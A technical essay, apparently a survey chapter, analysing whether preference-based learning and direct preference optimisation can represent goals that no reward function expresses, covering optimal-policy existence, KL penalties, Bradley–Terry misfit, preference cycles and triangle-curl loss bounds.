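Lecture slides from McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* argue that such goals are not unusual, and give the example of a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want as much power as possible, subject to three constraints in order of priority: enough flow for fish to pass, stable turbine speeds in the spawning weeks and a minimum volume of water in a reservoir. After a long time trying to write a suitable reward, the researchers turned to policy search, which tries changes to a policy and keeps those that improve it.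 Their best version cut violations of the stable-speed constraint from 22% under the plant's existing method to 3.7%, while violations of the lower-priority reservoir constraint rose from zero to 1.8%.

The plant is a good example of a goal with priorities, but a weaker example of learning without a reward, because the policy search still scored each policy by its annual power production plus a penalty for violations. The slides also conclude that methods such as DPO are justified, but that conclusion needs a further argument.

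A different definition of "best" can do without transitivity as well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) start with a margin for each pair of outcomes, such as the probability that people prefer the first outcome to the second, minus one half. They call a policy optimal if no rival has a positive average margin against it. In the circle of concise, friendly and detailed answers, any policy that always gives the same answer loses to another. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has an average margin of zero against every rival, so it is optimal.

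The 2026 paper proves that an unbeaten policy exists in any finite environment where every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. The unbeaten policy may have to randomise, but it can choose actions based on the current state alone. Being unbeaten is weaker than ranking first, because cyclic preferences may make it impossible to rank the policies.

### A reward that matches only the optimal behaviour

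An action is optimal at history h if taking it and then following an optimal policy leads to a result at least as good as taking any other action and then following an optimal policy. We write $\mathcal A^*(h)$ for the set of these actions. Any optimal policy can be used in this definition, since they are all equally good from every later history.

Colaço Carr and colleagues state that, under their three conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only optimal actions at every attainable history. The "if" half is right, but the "only if" half can fail. Suppose the inspector, who gives the same middle grade to everything between certain success and certain failure, grades a chatbot with two possible replies. One succeeds half the time, depending on the user, and the other always fails. A policy that picks between them by tossing a coin succeeds 25% of the time and gets the middle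 grade. No policy can get a higher grade, so this one is optimal even though it gives the failing reply, which is not an optimal action, half the time.

*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) therefore lists the existence of an optimal policy and this kind of match as separate properties. The match holds for deterministic policies. It also holds for randomised policies if mixing a worse option into the best one always makes the result worse. Convexity guarantees this condition, but Ben's ranking meets it without being convex.

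For goals like Erin's and Ben's, the match has a consequence that Colaço Carr and colleagues don't draw. Define a reward on histories by

$$r^*(h\cdot(a,o))=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }a\in\mathcal A^*(h),\\-1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with no reward for the opening observation. From any history, the expected future reward is minus the expected number of non-optimal actions still to come. Its highest possible value is zero, because every attainable history has at least one optimal action. A policy reaches zero from every attainable history exactly when it never takes a non-optimal action, and the policies that do this are the optimal policies for the original goal. In the given environment, then, some reward has exactly the same optimal policies as Erin's goal, although no reward expresses it. For the inspector the match is partial, since the reward excludes the coin-tossing policy.

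The existence result therefore rules out only a reward that reproduces the whole ranking. Some other reward could still lead to the right behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) makes a similar distinction between tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies and those defined by an ordering of policies.

But like the +1 and −1 reward that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe, $r^*$ ranks imperfect policies poorly, because it treats all mistakes alike. In Erin's example, suppose two policies both ask about the fabric, but one is then always polite and the other always curt. The polite one makes a mistake only on wool and gets −0.25, while the curt one makes a mistake on cotton and gets −0.75. Erin prefers the curt one, because its advice always works, while the polite one's advice fails 1% of the time overall.

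Such errors matter when training does not reach the optimal policy, as happens under a KL penalty. In the version of the wine-stain example with the poisonous recipe, $r^*$ gives 0 to the thorough answer and −1 to the short tip and the poison. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective would give the poisonous recipe 21% of the time, compared with 0.2% under Ann's scores.

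In a known environment, a small enough politeness bonus may avoid this. In the fabric example, a bonus of 0.01 ranks all the deterministic policies in Erin's order.

The reward $r^*$ can also stop matching Erin's preferences when the environment changes. Suppose that on another website 20% of users leave when the chatbot asks about the fabric. Asking there leads to working advice at most 80% of the time, so Erin would rather the chatbot answered at once, but $r^*$ still penalises doing so. Her ranking stays the same because it doesn't depend on the environment. A reward that expressed a whole ranking would still work in the new environment for the same reason.

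A reward estimated from data has no such guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any true reward there is another that looks the same in the training environment but can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the standard models for inferring a reward from behaviour guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change. So a reward that expresses the full ranking has an advantage in transfer, but fitting a reward model doesn't guarantee that advantage.

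Finally, $r^*$ doesn't help us find the best policy, because we can write $r^*$ down only once we know the optimal actions at every attainable history. Dana, by contrast, could calibrate her reward by comparing gambles between responses, without knowing which policy would be best in any particular environment.

### Agents with limited memory

The optimal policy may depend on the entire history, which a real agent often can't remember. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore ask when a feature-based policy can be optimal. This kind of policy must act the same way after any two histories of the same length that have the same feature, such as the same last few messages.

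Their answer uses the optimal action sets. An optimal feature-based policy exists if, whenever several attainable histories of the same length share a feature, at least one action is optimal after all of them. They state that this condition is also necessary, which is true if mixing in a worse option always makes the result worse. It is not true for the inspector, who may be satisfied with a coin toss between two actions that are each optimal after only one of the histories.

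The goal of answering two questions in the same units shows how strict the condition is. Suppose the agent remembers only the current question. The second reply is optimal only if it uses the same units as the first. Histories with metric and US first replies therefore share a feature but have no optimal action in common, so no feature-based policy is optimal. Always using metric needs no memory and matches the units every time, but it fails the definition only because it would respond badly after a US reply that it never gives.

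Checking optimal actions at every history is rarely practical, so Colaço Carr and colleagues also give conditions that don't require it. An optimal feature-based policy exists if the goal depends only on how often each feature–action pair occurs, the ranking of those frequencies is total, transitive and consistent, and the features satisfy the Markov Feature Assumption. Under this assumption, the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current feature and action, and the current feature, the action and the next observation together determine the next feature.

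A chatbot that remembers the last few messages meets the second part, since it can drop the oldest message and add the newest. The first part would require users to react only to those same messages, but a user who mentioned a bleach allergy at the start of a long conversation will still object when the chatbot recommends bleach an hour later. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the assumption strong and leave relaxing it to future work.

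## Does the existence of a best policy justify direct preference optimisation?

The argument for DPO is that it might suit goals that RLHF cannot represent, because a goal can have a best policy even if no reward function expresses it, and DPO trains a policy without fitting a reward model. Colaço Carr and colleagues come close to this argument but don't make it. They call it "interesting to study" whether agents can perform well without learning a reward model, and add that recent findings, including the DPO paper, show that "this may be the case". The McGill lecture slides go further and conclude that methods such as DPO are justified.

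The DPO paper supports the modest claim. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods. A developer can therefore skip the separate reward model and still do well. But Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that a hidden reward generates the comparisons, so in this form it isn't one of the learning strategies Colaço Carr and colleagues call for, which make no such assumption.

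The existence theorem guarantees that every total, transitive and consistent ranking has a best policy, without which learning the goal would have no well-defined solution. This guarantee applies to all learning methods, and for goals such as Erin's and Ben's, some reward function has the same optimal policies in a known environment. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer DPO to RLHF.

### From a best policy to a training loss

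The theorem defines the best policy by a ranking of trajectory distributions. The DPO loss does not use this ranking and depends only on the recorded comparisons, the reference policy and β. The policy that minimises the loss can differ from the theorem's best policy, even when a reward function expresses the goal.

In the harmless version of the wine-stain example, A, B and C have rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0. The policy with the highest expected reward always answers A, for an expected reward of 1.39. With a uniform reference and β at 1, DPO answers A four times in seven, and its expected reward is 0.99. Lowering β to 0.5 raises this to 1.19, and at 0.1 it is within 0.001 of the maximum. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that expected reward never falls as the weight on an entropy bonus shrinks, and notes that the argument extends to any convex penalty, which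 includes the KL penalty.

For a single reply, this also helps DPO with some goals that no reward expresses. Under a consistent ranking, randomising never beats the best option, so always giving the top-ranked response is a best policy. Ann and Ben both rank the thorough answer first, even though they disagree about gambles. If annotators' picks follow Bradley–Terry and favour that answer, DPO with a small β will almost always give it.

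This counts in DPO's favour, but only narrowly. The advantage depends on comparisons that identify the top response, which the existence theorem does not provide, and RLHF has it too.

### What comparisons of single responses can reveal

Convexity and interpolation are conditions on mixtures, but annotators compare only single responses. Any total and transitive ranking of finitely many responses can be turned into scores by giving the worst response 1, the next 2 and so on, with equal scores for ties. Ranking all policies by their expected score satisfies all four axioms and agrees with every comparison between single responses. Such comparisons therefore cannot show that convexity or interpolation fails, though they can reveal other problems, such as a cycle or choice rates that no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce.

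The missing information matters when a response has an uncertain result. For wool, where curt advice always works and polite advice works 96% of the time, Erin wants the chatbot to be curt. Suppose a colleague gives working advice a reward of 1 and adds a bonus of 0.1 if it is also polite. The polite advice has an expected reward of 0.96 × 1.1, or about 1.06, compared with 1 for the curt advice, so the colleague wants the chatbot to be polite.

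Both of them rank finished conversations in the same order, from best to worst: polite advice that worked, curt advice that worked, and advice that failed. If they also pick with the same frequencies, they produce the same data, so DPO trains the same policy for both, and that policy must be wrong for at least one of them.

Annotators could instead judge the advice before anyone tries it. If they knew the 96% figure, their picks would reflect how much risk they accept, and comparisons could identify the better reply. But they would rank only the gambles that the available replies offer. A developer couldn't infer from those picks how the annotators would rank other gambles, for instance if a new cleaning product changed the odds.

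DPO's implicit reward does not fill this gap. It has a size as well as an order, but the size comes from how often annotators pick each response. In the version with the poisonous recipe, the scores behind Ann's and Ben's picks, treated as utilities, make A with a 12% risk of the poison C as good as B for certain. Suppose the annotators become more careful when comparing A with B, and pick A nine times in ten instead of two times in three. The score of A rises to ln 9, or about 2.20, and the acceptable risk of poison rises to 31%, even though nobody has changed their mind about poison.

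Pitis also points out that doubling the reward has the same effect on a softmax policy as halving its temperature. In such a policy, probabilities grow exponentially with reward, and the temperature measures how random the choices are. We therefore can't separate the size of a reward from the consistency of the person choosing by looking at their choices alone. The axioms don't determine the right temperature either, so a developer has to choose β on other grounds.

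### A policy that rules nothing out

The formula for DPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is positive for any finite reward, so the trained policy can give any response that the reference policy can give. This is a serious defect for Ben, who accepts no risk of poisoning. His score is $-6e^{p}$ when the probability $p$ of poisoning is above zero. The table gives his score for DPO with a uniform reference and for always giving B.

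| Policy | A | B | C (poison) | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 66.5% | 33.3% | 0.22% | −6.013 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.0009% | −6.00005 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 2 in 10²⁵ | just below −6 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering β improves the score but never raises it above −6, while every policy that avoids C scores at least 0. Ben would rather have a chatbot that always gives the mediocre tip than any of the three DPO policies. Erin likewise ranks "always curt" above any policy that might give a wrong answer, because "always curt" never does.

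More data would not solve the problem. If annotators never picked C, training would keep lowering its score, but the score would still be finite after any finite amount of training. A developer can give C a probability of exactly zero by blocking it in both the reference and the trained policy. The safety then comes from the block, and the developer has to know in advance which responses to block.

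How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. At β = 0.1 the risk in the table is so small that few people would share Ben's objection to it. At β = 1, even a reference policy that gives C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B would produce a trained policy that poisons about 45 users in a million. Many people would object to that even if, unlike Ben, they were willing to trade off some risk. RLHF has the same optimum, so the objection applies to the KL-penalised objective and not to DPO in particular.

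Full support can be a problem even when a reward expresses the goal. In Pitis's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of all later rewards, while the risky action gives a reward of -25 and doubles that weight. Always choosing the safe action is best and has a value of 20. Pitis then adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability across actions. If the bonus has a weight above about 2.6, the equations for the agent's value have no finite solution, because the risky action always keeps some probability and amplifies later values. Pitis restores a solution by adding an axiom under which the distant future eventually stops mattering, whatever the policy.

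### The training objective violates consistency

DPO's own objective also breaks the condition on which the existence theorem relies. For a trajectory distribution P, write the objective as

$$J(P)=\mathbb E_P[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution that the reference policy produces. In the single-turn case the trained and reference policies face the same prompts, so this equals the usual objective averaged over prompts. Let $N=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)M$ be a mixture of two distributions. Expected reward is linear, and so is the part of the penalty that contains $\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Only the terms of the form $P\log P$ are left over, and they give

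$$J(N)=\alpha J(P)+(1-\alpha)J(M)+\beta\big[\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,N)+(1-\alpha)D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,N)\big].$$

The bracket is positive whenever P and M differ, so J is strictly concave. Now take two different distributions P and M with $J(P)=J(M)$, and let N be a mixture of them. Since M is at least as good as P, consistency requires M mixed with itself to be at least as good as P mixed with M. M mixed with itself is still M, so N should be no better than M. But N scores higher than M because J is strictly concave, which violates consistency.

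In the harmless wine-stain example, with β at 1 and a uniform reference, always answering A scores 0.29 and always answering B scores −0.41, so the first policy is strictly preferred. Mixing each policy half and half with "always A" reverses that preference, because the first still scores 0.29 while the second becomes an even split between A and B and scores 0.63.

Although J includes a reward, no reward function alone can represent its ranking of the even split above both "always A" and "always B", because the split's expected reward must lie between theirs. Lambert writes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives designers "license" to model preferences through expected value, but this does not extend to the KL penalty.

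J still has a best policy, and DPO's derivation starts from it. The same is true in longer conversations. At any point in a conversation, the penalty splits into a part that is already fixed and a part that depends on later replies, so the same policy remains best from there. Consistency is therefore sufficient for a best policy but not necessary.

The theorem's test for optimality fails here. The test accepts a policy if no single departure from that policy is an improvement. The untrained reference policy scores 0.69, while always giving A, B or C scores 0.29, −0.41 or −1.10 respectively. The reference policy therefore passes the test, even though training can improve it.

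So DPO's objective is itself a goal that has a best policy but that no reward expresses. This does little to help someone like Ben, because the objective isn't his goal. The penalty is a safeguard for training, and nobody values closeness to the reference for its own sake.

Pitis tries to give a principled reason for such a bonus. He studies entropy regularisation, which also violates the independence axiom wherever the agent chooses, and proposes to apply the axiom only to lotteries that the environment imposes on fixed plans, not to the agent's own choices. For those choices, he requires instead that the relative probability of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, that better actions be more likely, and that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. With at least three actions, these conditions lead to the softmax policy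 and the entropy bonus, which is then the value of choosing an action instead of having it imposed.

This repair falls outside the framework in which the existence theorem holds. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether a user gets A or B, while another chatbot makes the same fifty-fifty choice itself. The trajectory distributions are identical, so the Direct Preference Process has to treat them as equally good. But in Pitis's account, with a temperature of 1, the operator's coin toss is worth 1.04 and the chatbot's own choice is worth 1.73.

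It's also unclear why the difference should matter for a chatbot. Pitis motivates it with agents that keep learning and can change their behaviour when they reach a choice. A deployed model with fixed parameters draws a response at random, and the user receives the same text either way.

Pitis warns that the conditions on choice can be unsuitable for language models. Suppose a model has eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other response 9%. A KL penalty replaces the equal starting weights with the reference policy's probabilities, so it corrects the imbalance only if the reference policy already gives each paraphrase less probability than the other response.

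### A wider class of choice models

A different defence of DPO starts from how people choose instead of from what they want. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, replace the Bradley–Terry model with a much broader class. If choices satisfy their conditions, there is a utility u for each response and an increasing function F such that

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),\qquad F(z)+F(-z)\le 1.$$

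Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function $\sigma$ for F. Other curves are possible, and the two probabilities for a pair may add up to less than one because people can decline to choose. For example, if $F(z)=\sigma(z-0.5)$, someone faced with two equally good responses picks each about 38% of the time and abstains the remaining 24%. The subtracted constant corresponds to the margin that some successors of DPO include in their loss, so the framework gives that margin an interpretation.

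The framework also generalises the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues require that the policy from one round of training be the best starting point for the next, and show that the penalty must then be a Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL. The term that DPO cannot compute still cancels when two responses are compared. Their main theorem pairs any increasing training loss, convex or not, with any choice model in the class. They conclude that developers can change DPO's loss without having to tie it to a particular theory of choice.

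A method of DPO's general form can still have a theory of choice behind it even if annotators do not follow the logistic curve or judge every pair. Pitis notes that, for comparisons of only two options, his condition on relative probabilities does not imply the logistic curve either. The experimental support is thin. In what Zhou and colleagues call a toy experiment, an unusual loss beat a standard exponential one 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the time at three settings.

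But the framework still requires a utility for every response, and the difference between two utilities must determine the choice rate. It cannot represent Clara, who picks the better response 90% of the time whatever the gap. If she picks A over B and B over C at the same rate, the two gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large and she would have to pick A over C more than 90% of the time. The framework cannot represent majority cycles either. Since F(0) is at most one half, a response that wins more than half the time must have the higher utility, so each response in a cycle would need a higher utility than itself.

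The framework also doesn't represent attitudes to risk. It includes lotteries between two responses, but defines the choice probabilities for a lottery as the weighted average of those for its two responses. Suppose Ben chooses between the short tip and a lottery that gives the thorough answer 99% of the time and poison 1% of the time. He would never pick the lottery, but under the definition he picks it 66% of the time. In effect, the definition describes someone who sees which response the lottery has produced before choosing. Zhou and colleagues mention that evaluators could be shown the lotteries directly. That might reveal Ben's attitude to risk, but his answers would then contradict the definition.

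The freedom to pair any loss with any choice model is also limited, because a mismatched pair can give the wrong utilities. For each pair of responses, DPO's logistic loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the log-odds of the recorded picks, whatever process produced them. Suppose people choose according to the linear model $F(z)=(1+z)/2$, for utility gaps $z$ between −1 and 1, and the true gap is 1/3. They pick the better response two times in three, so DPO fits a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Under the linear model, that gap predicts a rate of 85% instead of 67%.

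The theorem permits the pairing because it concerns proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. A proper loss for comparisons has one part for each possible outcome, and the theorem matches the training loss to only one of them. Training applies that part to every record, with the winner listed first. This recovers the true choice rates if the two parts are mirror images, as they are for DPO with Bradley–Terry, but not for every pairing the theorem allows. A developer who believes people choose by some other curve therefore still has to pick a loss that suits that curve.

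## What does direct preference optimisation learn when no score fits the comparisons?

Ben's goal has no expected-reward form, yet his choices between single responses can follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In other cases, no set of scores reproduces the rates at which annotators pick one response over another. DPO still produces a policy from such data, but that policy depends heavily on which pairs the annotators compared.

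From here on, A, B and C are the concise, friendly and detailed answers from the majority cycle. A third of the annotators hold each of the three rankings, and they always pick the response they rank higher. A randomly drawn annotator therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Unless stated otherwise, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

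Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons without assuming that any scores lie behind them. For a single prompt, their main result is that the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\mathcal L(s)=\text{constant}+\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response i, $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve i and j, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotators pick i over j. Each KL divergence is between two coin tosses, one with the true probability and one with the probability predicted from the scores. The constant comes from the randomness of the annotators' choices, which no scores can remove.

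If some scores reproduce every choice rate, all the divergences can be zero. Otherwise, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' choices, giving more weight to pairs they compare more often. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for reward models. DPO minimises the same loss with its implicit rewards as the scores, so a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same Bradley–Terry model.

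They also checked the result on synthetic data. They trained one network on choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model, and another on choices that did not follow any Bradley–Terry model but were closest to that same one. With 131,072 comparisons, both networks had learned nearly the same scores. The average error in the predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points for the first network and 6.6 for the second. More data cannot reduce the second error below the distance between the true choice rates and those of the closest model.

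At the minimum, a small change to any one score must leave the loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to $s_i$ gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\qquad\text{for every }i.$$

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses this condition for pairs in which both responses are sampled independently from the same distribution. The left side is the share of comparisons that response i wins, and the right side is the share the scores predict. DPO thus matches each response's total wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

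Suppose annotators compare all three pairs in the cycle equally often. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other responses and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores predict the same overall win rate, so all the implicit rewards are zero and DPO returns the reference policy.

On these comparisons, DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, whatever that policy is and whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, so does the trained policy, although annotators would prefer a policy that always gives B to this one 58% of the time. They would not prefer any policy to an even split between the three answers more than half the time, but DPO produces that split only if the reference policy already has it.

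DPO would also return the reference policy if every annotator were indifferent between all three answers. The average loss would be 0.693 in both cases, so you can't tell from the loss whether people have no preferences or strong preferences that form a cycle. A predictor that assigned each pair its own probability could reduce the loss to 0.637 for the cycle but couldn't improve on 0.693 for the indifferent annotators.

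### Total wins and majority winners

When every pair of responses is compared equally often, a response with more total wins always gets a higher score. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites a related finding by Gölz and colleagues that DPO effectively acts as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their total support across pairwise contests.

A response that beats every other one head to head can still lose a Borda count. Suppose annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. A beats both B and C, but its win rates add up to 1.2, while B's add up to 1.3. With equal sampling, DPO gives A a probability of 40%, B 46% and C 14%. Lowering β widens B's lead, and at β = 0.1, B gets 81% and A gets 19%.

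DPO seems to fail in a different way in an example from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). The example has four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that DPO with a penalty weight of 0.1 favoured the first response, and they attribute this to its 99% win rate over the second.

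If all pairs are equally common, the choice rates alone can't explain that result. The fourth response's win rates against its three rivals add up to 2.25, compared with 1.49 for the first, so the fourth must have the higher score at the optimum. If both responses in each pair come independently from one distribution, the first can score higher than the fourth only if the second response makes up more than half of the samples.

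### Which pairs the annotators compare

If Bradley–Terry holds, changing the mix of compared pairs does not change the scores, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. If it fails, the mix determines the errors in the fitted scores.

Suppose annotators whose preferences form the cycle never compare A with C. The remaining comparisons fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with score gaps of ln 2 between A and B and between B and C. DPO then gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7, and predicts that annotators pick A over C with probability 4/5, when the true probability is 1/3.

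The policy is the same as in the wine-stain example, where the prediction of 4/5 was correct. Without comparisons between A and C, the two groups of annotators produce identical data, so more comparisons of the same two pairs would not distinguish them.

The next table varies the share of comparisons between A and C, and splits the rest evenly between the other two pairs.

| Share of A–C comparisons | A | B | C | Predicted rate of A over C |
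|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 29% | 14% | 80% |
| 20% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 58% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% | 33% | 38% | 43% |

Depending on the mix, DPO favours A, C or neither, even though no annotator has changed their mind. By symmetry, another mix would favour B.

Sometimes no score fits the comparisons even when the responses have a clear order. Suppose annotators pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choice in each pair matches the order A, B, C. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates imply a rate of about 84% for A over C, so no scores fit all three.

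When all pairs are equally common, DPO gets the order right. It predicts that A beats B about 60% of the time, B beats C about 60% and A beats C about 70%, and it gives A a probability of 48%, B 31% and C 21%. If annotators never compare B with C, however, DPO has to score B below C. It then predicts that C beats B 61% of the time, when C actually wins only 30%.

The reversal can also happen when all three pairs occur. Suppose a model that already favours A writes the responses, producing A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. Most comparisons involving B or C are then against A, and C does better against A than B does. DPO again ranks C above B, with a predicted win rate of 58% for C over B.

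*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that such reversals cannot happen under a stronger condition. If each response in the order has a higher win rate than the next one against every opponent, DPO keeps the order whatever distribution the responses come from. Any Bradley–Terry model that gives each response a different score meets this condition. The example fails it because C beats A 40% of the time, while B beats A only 30% of the time.

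### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest model to write the responses for the next set of comparisons, so the mix of pairs changes as the model changes.

Suppose the model leans slightly towards A in the cycle. A then appears in more comparisons, which raises C's score because C beats A. The next model leans towards C, the one after that towards B, and then the lean returns to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives when these rotations persist instead of dying out. If the reference policy stays fixed and the latest model writes all the responses, the rotations persist when β is below about 0.38 for the cycle used here. Only a policy that starts exactly at the even split is sure to stay there.

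If the developer also uses each trained model as the next reference policy, the rotations persist at every β. The process settles if the reference stays at least partly fixed and a large enough share of the responses comes from a source that doesn't change. So a cycle in the preferences may leave the policy unchanged after a single round but can keep changing it over many rounds.

### Scores that come from the way developers build pairs

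Some developers build pairs without asking anyone to compare them. They take the winner from a strong model and the loser from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit Bradley–Terry if the two models write their responses independently. The score of a response is then

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability that the strong model gives the response and $p_-$ is the probability that the weak model does.

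For example, suppose the strong model gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the weak model gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The odds of A winning over B are (0.6 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.2), or three to one. The odds are five to one for B over C and 15 to one for A over C, which is the product of the other two odds, as Bradley–Terry requires.

These scores describe the two models, not anyone's judgement of the answers, so a good Bradley–Terry fit is no evidence that people have scores in mind. If the weak model is also the reference policy and β is 1, DPO multiplies $p_-$ by $p_+/p_-$, which reproduces the strong model.

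Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may fail if a developer writes the winner by editing the loser, since the two responses are then not independent. But dependence doesn't prove that Bradley–Terry fails. Their theorem also shows that whenever Bradley–Terry holds, some process with independent responses would produce the same choice rates, but the actual process may be different.

They also study how firmly the comparisons tie the responses together, which they call connectivity. When it is low, two sets of scores can make similar predictions for the compared pairs but differ widely elsewhere. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on the two safety-focused data sets, which had low connectivity to the test data, gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. Training on Reddit comparisons, which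 had the highest connectivity, gave 78%, and training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%.

This is consistent with their theory, but the four data sets differ in many ways besides connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the experiment measures agreement with that model's scores rather than with people's preferences.

### Measuring the failure with triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how much loss remains even with the best possible scores. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds that annotators pick $y$ over $y'$. For three responses, the curl is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

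$$\operatorname{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

Differences between scores always have a curl of zero, but the cycle has a curl of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The example with a clear order has a curl of about 1.29, which is the sum of the log-odds for A over B (0.85), B over C (0.85) and C over A (−0.41).

Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over triples of responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons:

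$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{curl}(Y_1,Y_2,Y_3)^2\big].$$

Triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds, ignoring pairs that never occur. When we draw three responses uniformly from A, B and C, six of the 27 possible triples contain all three. The others repeat a response, so their curl is zero. Triangle-curl is therefore 6/27 × (3 ln 2)², or about 0.96, for the cycle, and about 0.37 for the example with a clear order.

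To link $\mathcal I$ to the loss, Wills and colleagues first prove that the score differences closest to the true log-odds have a mean squared error of $\mathcal I/3$. In the cycle, equal scores are off by ln 2 for every pair of different responses. Both draws give the same response a third of the time, and then there is no error, so the mean squared error is 2/3 × (ln 2)², which equals $\mathcal I/3$.

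The second step turns this error into loss. The second derivative of the logistic loss is never more than 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most e²/8. If there is no limit on the scores, the lowest achievable excess loss is therefore at most

$$\frac18\cdot\frac{\mathcal I}{3}=\frac{\mathcal I}{24}.$$

Excess loss is the loss above that of a predictor that can give every pair its true rate. For the cycle, the excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses. These pairs make up two thirds of the draws, so the average is about 0.038, compared with a bound of about 0.040. For the example with a clear order, the excess loss is about 0.014 and the bound is about 0.015.

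### When triangle-curl gives a lower bound

The lower bound needs stronger conditions. There must be a number δ between 0 and 1/2 such that all the true choice rates, and all the rates predicted by any permitted scores, lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. The excess loss is then at least

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I.$$

In practice the developer would have to cap the scores to keep the predicted rates from getting arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. For the cycle, δ can be anything below 1/3, and the lower bound approaches 0.018 as δ approaches 1/3. The proof supports a stronger bound, with δ(1 − δ) in place of δ², which approaches 0.036. The true value of 0.038 then lies in the narrow range between 0.036 and 0.040.

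The published bound is much less informative if annotators strongly favour one response in some pairs. If they pick one response 99% of the time, δ must be below 0.01, and the bound falls below 1/60,000 of the triangle-curl.

### Why a larger model does not help

For neural networks, the upper bound of Wills and colleagues has two parts. One measures the network's error in approximating the best scores and shrinks as the network gets deeper and wider. The other is $\mathcal I/24$, which depends only on the annotators and on which responses they compare.

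A table with a separate entry for A, B and C can already hold any three scores, and their differences always have zero curl, so adding parameters would not help represent the cycle. More comparisons help with estimating the best scores, but even the best scores leave an excess loss of 0.038. To represent the cycle, a model would have to take both responses as input and predict the outcome for that pair.

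This is a separate problem from a limited policy class.

### Excess loss and wrong choices

Wills and colleagues relate the loss to behaviour through contextual preference accuracy, which measures how often training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. A tie counts as half correct. This accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. High accuracy does not guarantee better answers, since both responses may have become less likely.

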